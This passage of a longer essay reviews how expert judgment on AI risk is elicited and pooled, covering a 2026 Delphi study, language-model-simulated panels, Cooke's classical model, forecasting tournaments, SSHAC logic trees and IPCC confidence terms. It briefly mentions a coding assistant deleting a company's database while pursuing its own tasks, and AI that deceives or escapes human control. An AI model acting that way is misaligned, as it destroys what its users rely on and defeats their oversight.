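The largest Delphi study on AI risk so far is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025. Panellists needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

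The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once for *business as usual*, with no extra measures against AI risks, and once for *pragmatic mitigations*, with cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. Between rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers, along with other experts' comments and summaries of them.

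Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for every risk.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
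| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might vary if the team had drawn a different set of similar experts, not how far apart the experts' estimates were. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, including dangerous capabilities and concentration of power.

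### Where the panel agreed and where it did not

For vulnerability and responsibility, the team counted a rating on the five-point scale as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The second condition stops an even split between 3, 4 and 5 from counting as agreement. (A supplement to the paper puts this figure at 50%, and the captions of the charts mention only the first condition, so a reader cannot be sure which rule produced the marked results.)

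The panel agreed most at the ends of the scale. It rated AI users and affected members of the public as most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Among the vulnerability ratings, 81% of those with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") met the consensus standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The consensus rule accounts for some of this difference. The median can only be 5 if about half the panel chose 5, so these ratings are already close to meeting the second condition, whereas the median can be 3 even when hardly anyone chose 3.

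The study set no consensus threshold for severity because the standard thresholds do not fit the kind of answers it collected. The team asked each expert to spread probability over all five severity levels, since a single choice would have hidden the expert's uncertainty. That is a good reason to avoid a threshold, but it means that the catastrophe figures are averages and do not show that the experts agreed. The experts also did not agree much on priorities. When all 272 could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%.

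Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement over vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They describe disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, because it depends on values. For example, experts cannot use evidence alone to decide how to divide blame between a company that rents out computers and a customer who misuses an AI system on them. One panellist compared AI to a knife, whose maker we do not blame for stabbings. Another put most of the responsibility on developers, comparing it to the responsibility of social media platforms for misinformation.

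The distinction between facts and values helps show which disputes are tractable, but the survey questions blur it. The team defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one rating. Only obligation is clearly a matter of values. If one expert rates a cloud company's responsibility 2 and another rates it 5, they may disagree about what the company ought to do, or about what it is able to do, which is a question of fact. Some disputes about vulnerability were about what the word meant. One panellist wrote that governance actors "aren't vulnerable to governance failures, they are responsible for it."

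The paper and its supplements give no figures for how far answers moved between rounds, so readers cannot tell how much of the agreement existed from the start and how much the feedback produced. In the published comments, one panellist reports raising the rating for schools' vulnerability to interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable after reading other comments, citing student data and errors spreading between tools. Another read the comments on AI systems that fail under unusual conditions and kept the same ratings, giving an example from bank fraud detection. Comments like these help readers check why experts disagreed or changed their minds, but the team published only three to five for each risk, too few to show how many panellists changed their ratings or by how much.

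Feedback also helped expose differences in meaning. Several panellists doubted that AI systems can have goals of their own. Another replied that a coding assistant that deletes a company's database while working through its own list of tasks is already pursuing one. The two sides might well agree about what the assistant did and what it would do next, but mean different things by "goal". Another round is most likely to help with disputes like this. The paper suggests adversarial collaboration for disagreements that remain after the last round.

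### How much weight the headline can bear

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public web page for the study, leads with the finding that 18 of 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. The paper more cautiously describes the figures as summaries of expert belief and warns that small changes to the severity scale could push individual risks across the 10% line. The interval for false information already includes values below 10%.

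The new study's "catastrophic" category includes more than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, and a worldwide loss of privacy, so it groups human extinction with a financial loss. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2030. The new study's figure for dangerous capabilities is 21.5%, about 60 times higher, but both figures could be right because the tournament's event requires roughly 800 times as many deaths as the study's threshold.

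Financial losses may account for much of the difference. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If it cost $300 billion a year and AI raised that by 7%, the extra losses would pass $100 billion within five years. The severity scale lists amounts but doesn't specify whether to add up losses over several years. One panellist thought it would be extremely hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year, which also comes to $100 billion over five years. Others asked whether to count all harm or only harm that would not have happened without AI. The study did not give separate probabilities for the ten kinds of harm, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% refers to mass death.

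The choice of panellists probably raised the figures too. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, it could trace 163 who took part (20%). The other participants came through professional networks or an open form on which people could nominate themselves. People who worry about AI risks have more reason to volunteer for a three-round study of them. Letting experts rate only their own subjects adds to the problem, because someone who considers rogue AI a fantasy is unlikely to claim expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both concerns. They also say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but for an estimate of 20%, that range runs from 2% to 100%.

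Some of the panels were small. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, at 12%, but in a panel of 34, two people who answer 50% account for about three of those 12 percentage points. The question on the welfare of AI systems had 48 experts but a worse problem, because the severity scale did not cover harm to an AI system. The team left the results out of its main charts because panellists had answered different questions.

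The study is therefore good evidence that a large group of specialists takes many AI risks seriously, and it records some of their reasons. But it provides little support for the claim that any particular catastrophe has a one in five chance of happening, and it barely addresses the dispute over extinction. Adding up the 24 probabilities would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap and the panel never estimated the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

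### Panels simulated by language models

Because a human panel takes months, researchers have tried giving the same questions to language models. Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for nine types of cyberattack, but had human answers for only one. They told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five invented specialists. For the type of attack the human experts had studied, the simulated panel's probabilities differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans', and its members disagreed less. The team used only one round because they found that a second made little difference. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

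Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Fritz also worked on the SaferAI project, so the two studies are not independent. They began with questions whose answers they knew. They showed a panel the scores of various AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, hid one score, and asked the panel to estimate it. This table compares the average errors, in percentage points, of panels run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with the errors from guessing the other agents' average score.

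| Set of tasks | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between the panels' estimates and the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation fell to 0.30 within each type of task on BountyBench and below zero on the other two sets, so the panels had been using knowledge about the agents as well as patterns in the numbers. The models had not simply memorised the scores either, since their errors were about three to four times as large when they were asked to recall the Cybench results without seeing any others.

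These results are impressive, but estimating one AI agent's score from the scores of similar agents is much easier than estimating the risk of something that has never happened. The test also used a single round, so it measured the models' knowledge, not the effect of Delphi feedback.

Comparisons with human panels gave mixed results. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated how likely criminals with AI help were to develop working malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of one of them. The simulated panels did worse on distant or open-ended questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known study of melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For the number of ransomware attackers using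 the most capable AI, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are more like these questions than like the hacking scores.

Disagreement also shrinks in simulated panels. In the repeat of the SaferAI study, estimates from different invented specialists on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the specialists saw the feedback. When the same specialist ran on two different models, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. The invented biographies therefore added little lasting variety, and the choice of model mattered more. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round spread and differences between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

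One question shows how the flattening can happen. Experts had to estimate the average ransom, using an information sheet that said 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was meant to be about victims who pay, and the human panel read it that way. On each model, four of the five simulated experts instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth expert on Opus 4.1 answered $575,000. After the feedback reported a mean of $254,000 and one notably higher estimate, this expert dropped to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." The only expert on that panel with the intended reading gave it up because it was in the minority. The corresponding expert on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and pointed out that the others might be confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

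Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' step-by-step reasoning. It did not appear in Opus 4.1's written rationales, the part that a Delphi panel normally sees. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every first-round estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. A full repeat of the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1. Organisers could therefore cheaply test a questionnaire on simulated experts and fix its ambiguities before asking real experts. But a simulated panel cannot replace the people in a dispute over AI risk, because its answers do not show what any real sceptic or concerned expert believes, or what would change their mind.

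## Should some experts count for more than others?

Simple averages and most Delphi panels count every expert equally, which is wasteful if some experts are much better judges of uncertainty than others. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) note in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that age, experience and colleagues' recommendations rarely identify the person who will outperform the group. The alternative is to test the experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for this, the *classical model*, in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat.

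### The classical model step by step

The organisers first write *seed questions*, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts do not know. The experts answer these along with the questions of interest, giving three numbers for each quantity: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it has a 50% chance of falling below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

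These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so a well-calibrated expert should find that about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers land in the four intervals. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the actual shares s₁ to s₄. The distance between them is:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

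With M seed questions, the *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2M × I(s, p))

Here χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard measure of the gap between expected and observed counts. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

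Calibration alone would reward experts who commit to very little. With ten seed questions, someone whose ranges are so wide that they always contain the truth can still score 0.55. The model therefore adds an *information score*, which measures how far an expert's answer is from spreading the probability evenly over the whole range of possible values. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range covered by the four intervals:

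information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The analyst averages this over the seed questions and multiplies the two scores. An expert's weight is proportional to the product if the calibration score reaches a cutoff, and zero if it doesn't:

weight ∝ calibration × information, if calibration ≥ cutoff

The pooled forecast is a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions. The software tries different cutoffs and keeps the one whose pooled forecast scores best on the seed questions.

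### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose Amara and Felix predict ten AI benchmark scores, each between 0 and 100. Amara's ranges typically span 40 points, such as 30 to 70, and Felix's typically span 20, such as 40 to 60.

| | Amara | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
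| Product | 0.46 | 0.016 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 97% | 3% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Felix's ranges are twice as informative, but half of the true answers fell outside them, when only one in ten should have. Experts' calibration scores often differ by a factor of ten or more, while their information scores usually differ by much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for serious overconfidence.

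Now both experts predict a new score. Amara answers 30, 50 and 70, and Felix answers 40, 50 and 60. The model spreads the probability evenly within each interval, so Amara's answers imply a 27.5% chance of a score above 60 and Felix's imply a 5% chance. Equal weights give about 16%. The model's weights give 27% without the cutoff and 27.5% with it.

Scores based on only ten questions are less precise than they look. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions but different middle values on four of them. One expert got those four middle values exactly right but scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the middle value. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between scores above 0.05. Yet the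 weights are proportional to the scores, so the expert with the better guesses would get less than half the weight of the other. Hanea and Nane also recommend at least 15 seed questions for most studies, up from the usual eight to ten.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Most experts do badly on the seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that about three quarters of the 530 experts in 49 studies scored below 0.05. Pooled forecasts do much better, even with equal weights, so the case for performance weights depends on how much they improve on equal weights.

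Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. To test whether the advantage would hold on other questions, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Similarly, statisticians who combine forecasting models have often found that carefully optimised weights do no better on new data than equal ones.

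Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose two experts say that a coin lands heads with probability 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pooled forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head favours the second expert in the same way. Each test therefore gives extra weight to the expert who thought the missing answer less likely.

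In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke later set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, using every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 after Cooke's team added more studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 of 49 studies would be less than one in five million.

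The statistical case that performance weighting has *some* advantage is therefore strong. Users mostly gain narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, which means their ranges were roughly half as wide. Their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is small and many users would accept it.

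Performance weighting makes single best guesses only modestly more accurate than equal weighting does. Cooke's team report that it brings predictions 65% closer to the truth than averaging the experts' middle values, but most of that improvement comes from asking experts for ranges and combining their whole distributions, which achieves 46% with equal weights. Equal weighting therefore leaves errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting does (1.65 / 1.46 = 1.13). In one study, 48 experts estimated the number of contaminated beef samples, which was actually 200. The average of their middle values was 533, while the equally weighted and performance-weighted distributions both had middle values close to 200.

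Cooke's team tested whether the experts who scored well were only lucky or less tired that day. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts with no lasting differences in skill. If only luck separated the real experts, the real panel's average calibration score should beat that of the typical shuffled panel in about half of the 49 studies, and beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three. It beat the typical shuffled panel in 42 studies and 95% of the shuffled panels in 20. Experts clearly do differ in their skill at answering seed questions. It is harder to establish whether those differences carry over to the questions of interest, since organisers usually ask experts those questions because nobody can check the answers.

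Bolger and Rowe (2015) attack performance weighting in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because the expertise that matters is so hard to measure. Cooke (2015), replying under the same title, objected that they had ignored the large public record of expert performance. Both have a point, because the record shows that weights work across similar questions, while Bolger and Rowe's doubt applies most when the questions of interest are unlike the seed questions. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable tests of it, although anybody can download the data. Hemming's team tried it on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that performance weights can improve a panel's judgments, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They saw the method's main benefit as checking that the final pooled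 judgment is trustworthy, whichever weights the organisers use.

### Which AI questions could be seeds?

The best seed questions are predictions in the same field and format as the questions of interest. AI has plenty of candidates, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and electricity use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that collected forecasts of five benchmarks related to AI research, and the median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results. Seeds like these would be nearly ideal for a question about next year's models.

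Seed questions are much less suitable for forecasts of existential catastrophe. Hanea and Nane accept seed questions from a neighbouring subject when nothing better exists. In their example, a parasite was new to one species of oyster, so the organisers asked about other pairings of parasites and oysters. The jump from forecasting a benchmark score to forecasting the fate of humanity is much bigger. It involves predicting what people, companies and governments will do, and the XPT showed that experts can agree about AI's abilities while disagreeing about the consequences.

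The question format is also wrong, because analysts use the classical model for quantities such as scores and costs, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one type of question to carry over to another, and cite studies in which people who were better at giving ranges were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

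Seed questions are also harder to use for rare events. Ten or twenty can be enough to tell whether an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow. But the dispute over AI is partly about whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 1%, and it would take thousands of questions to test whether events an expert rates at 0.1% happen about once in a thousand times.

The choice of score also affects which experts count for more. Cooke gives an example of two weather forecasters who each assign a probability of rain, from 5% to 95%, to each of 1,000 days. For the first, it rains on 5% of the "5%" days, 15% of the "15%" days, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The classical model ranks the first forecaster higher because they are perfectly calibrated. A quadratic score, which belongs to the same family as the Brier score, ranks the second higher,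 and the second might also be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An organiser who weights AI experts should choose which kind of skill to reward before seeing which experts benefit.

### What the XPT forecasts showed by 2025

The XPT offers a direct check on whether near-term accuracy can settle the long-term dispute. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to four AI results that later occurred.

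| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
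| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more, which is some reason to trust the experts more. The four results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as a single event and use the averages, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' across all four results would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

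The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts may simply expect faster progress in their own fields, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

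Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, more than five times as much. Individuals also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. (Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules.)

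Participants' accuracy on these 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so giving them extra weight would not have reliably raised or lowered the group's risk estimate. We therefore can't use these questions to determine whether the sceptics or the concerned experts are right, though this doesn't mean both groups are equally likely to be right. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%.

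### A panel that answers every month

The Institute began a larger effort, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025, and it is due to run until 2028. Each month it puts new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. One aim is to find out which schools of thought make the most accurate predictions.

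Weighting experts by profession would change little. In the first three rounds, the Institute compared the answers of different professions 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. The disagreement is within professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if we knew which expert to trust, about half of the variation would remain on average, because that expert is also unsure.

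Most of LEAP's main forecasts are for 2030 and 2040, so its record of accuracy will take years to build, though some of the long-range questions can resolve early. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave at most 30%. If this happens, the optimists' Brier scores, which measure squared error, will be at most 0.036 on this question, and the pessimists' will be at least 0.49.

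It would be a mistake to reweight the panel on a result like that, because the question can resolve before 2040 only if the answer is yes. Until AI succeeds, the question stays open and the pessimists get no credit for being right. The XPT's question about the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold has the same problem. A track record based on all the questions resolved so far will favour people who expect fast progress, whether or not they are better forecasters. Organisers can avoid this by scoring only questions whose scheduled closing date has passed, including those where the event did not happen.

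LEAP also lets outsiders see how opinions change. The round that produced the dates for artificial general intelligence described earlier was the first in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the opening round, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions helps outsiders audit a dispute, provided that they can rely on the summaries of what people were asked.

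### The dispute over a 23% chance

In November 2025, readers found a mismatch between what a LEAP survey had asked and how the Institute reported the answers. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, shortens years of research to days and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

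A share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. In the same way, one panelist might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", in which case there is no chance of its getting a majority. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average vote share of 23%:

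expected share = sum over possible futures of (probability of that future × share choosing "rapid" in it)

The expected share equals the probability of the scenario only if the panel will be unanimous. The wording also left it unclear whether to give this average or the most likely result, so the second panelist could reasonably have answered zero.

One of the report's authors defended the format. Asking about the panel's later verdict lets the organisers reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective test, much as reciprocal scoring did in the XPT. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the report should still have described the answer accurately. The Institute had corrected the wording by early December, and the report now gives the figure as the percentage of panelists expected to choose the scenario.

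A second complaint was that even the slow scenario sounded ambitious, since it had AI handling half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours. The author replied that some panelists thought the world had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. People who disagree that much about the present can mean very different things by the same forecast for 2030.

The critics could find the error because the Institute had published the exact questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about a February 2026 round on when AI would match superforecasters. It argues that the Institute's summary left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it too could check the summary against the report.

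### Weighing models instead of people

Earthquake engineers handle lasting disagreement differently. In the 1980s, two large American studies estimated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants and got very different average results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. In its 1997 report, the committee concluded that many of the problems came more from how the studies had used their experts than from the science.

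The SSHAC process gives people separate roles. *Proponents* argue for a particular model, such as one of how quickly shaking weakens with distance. *Evaluators* question the proponents, examine the data, and judge how credible each model is, setting aside any model they have championed. *Integrators* then build a combined model from these judgments. In the most common version for nuclear sites, one team both evaluates and integrates. In the most elaborate version, several evaluators each make their own assessment and a separate integrator combines them.

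The work usually includes three workshops. The first identifies the important issues and the available data, the second has proponents of rival models debate each other, and the third shows the team which of its preliminary choices affect the result most. Peer reviewers follow the project from the start, so they can object while the team can still make changes. They check both the technical reasoning and whether the team considered the full range of views.

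The purpose of the exercise is to capture the range of expert views. The 1997 report told integrators to represent the views that the informed technical community would hold if it had studied the problem. Guidance from 2012 changed the target to the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The team doesn't have to agree on the best model, and it can't drop a model merely because few people support it.

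The result is a *logic tree*, in which each fork is a question with several defensible answers and each branch has a weight. Suppose models A and B of where earthquakes start have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and models C and D of how the ground shakes have weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Path | Weight | Dangerous shakings per 100,000 years | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
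| A, then D | 0.28 | 4 | 1.12 |
| B, then C | 0.18 | 5 | 0.90 |
| B, then D | 0.12 | 20 | 2.40 |
| Average | | | 4.84 |

The least credible path contributes half of the average hazard. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can see this and recalculate. The tree also keeps each path's models together, so it avoids mixing premises from people who reject each other's assumptions.

Cooke's supporters would object that nobody in this process has to pass a test, so the weights depend on the evaluators' good judgment. That judgment can matter a lot, as the Swiss nuclear industry found when it used the most elaborate version of the process in the early 2000s. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued in 2005 that the process had accumulated the experts' uncertainties until the estimated hazard was implausibly high.

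### Who decides what is defensible about AI?

Seismologists argue about models, but they share catalogues of past earthquakes, recordings of ground motion and the laws of physics. This lets an evaluator reject a model that predicts far more earthquakes than have happened. AI researchers have no catalogue of past takeovers, and some of them regard the other side's way of reasoning as unscientific. The respondent in Field's survey who objected to projecting AI progress from a graph was denying that the method belonged on the logic tree at all, rather than giving it a low weight.

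Suppose evaluators consider two models of advanced AI. In the first, AI remains a controllable tool and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. In the second, it becomes an agent that people may fail to control, and the risk is 20%. If the evaluators exclude the second model as indefensible, their estimate is 0.1%. If they give it a weight of 5%, the average is 1.1%, and with a weight of 50% it is about 10%. The minister from the earlier example, whose safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 5%, should buy it if the second model deserves a weight of more than about 25%. SSHAC leaves this weighting to the evaluators' judgment, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

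Choosing different evaluators would not solve this, because each camp would expect the other's nominees to draw the boundary in the wrong place. Generalists with no stake in the dispute might be more acceptable, but the superforecasters in the XPT were supposed to be neutral in this way and became one of the sides. A nuclear regulator can decide that a study is good enough and require plants to act on it, but no body has that authority over estimates of AI catastrophe. A full SSHAC study also takes years, and the systems under discussion would be replaced several times before it was finished.

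The process is better suited to narrower questions on which both sides accept some of the same data, such as how much a particular model helps criminals with ransomware attacks. Separating the roles could still help with the larger dispute. Proponents from each camp would have to present their model to people whose job is to understand it, and the evaluators would have to write down why they excluded a branch. If the evaluators can't agree on the boundary, they could publish one tree with several sets of weights, including one that each camp accepts, instead of a single average. The minister would then get several answers and see the branch on which they diverge.

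## How does the IPCC put evidence and disagreement into words?

A minister who gets several estimates instead of one also needs to know how well supported each is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for 195 governments, has spent more than twenty years developing a vocabulary for this. Its authors review published research instead of doing new research for the reports. They decide what the literature supports and attach a standard term to each main finding to show how certain it is.

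*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. *Confidence* is a verbal grade for how well a finding is supported, based on the evidence and on agreement about it, and is not a probability. *Likelihood* is a verbal label for a stated range of probability, such as "likely" for 66 to 100%. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. The two scales could distinguish Lohn's two imaginary experts, who gave the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence.

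These rules still seem to be in use. The IPCC works in cycles of about seven years, and it deliberately kept the 2010 note for its sixth cycle so that readers could compare the results with the fifth. The seventh cycle began in 2023. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop that February, which the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC's Executive Committee has discussed uncertainty language (IPCC, 2026), but there is no sign of a replacement. Drafting is well under way, and outside experts had from August to October to review the first draft of the new physical science report (IPCC, 2026).

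### The grid of evidence and agreement

IPCC authors first grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. They then grade agreement in the scientific literature as low, medium or high, so a team whose members all agree should still write "low agreement" if the field is split.

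The two grades give nine combinations. Mastrandrea and colleagues have explicit rules for six of them.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
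| Low agreement | The two grades only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

When IPCC authors cannot give a confidence level or a probability, they report only the grades for evidence and agreement, for example "medium evidence, low agreement". Mastrandrea and colleagues call these *summary terms*.

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level, and two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same evidence and agreement. The IPCC asks authors to reserve "low" and "very low" for matters of major concern and to explain why they are reporting such findings.

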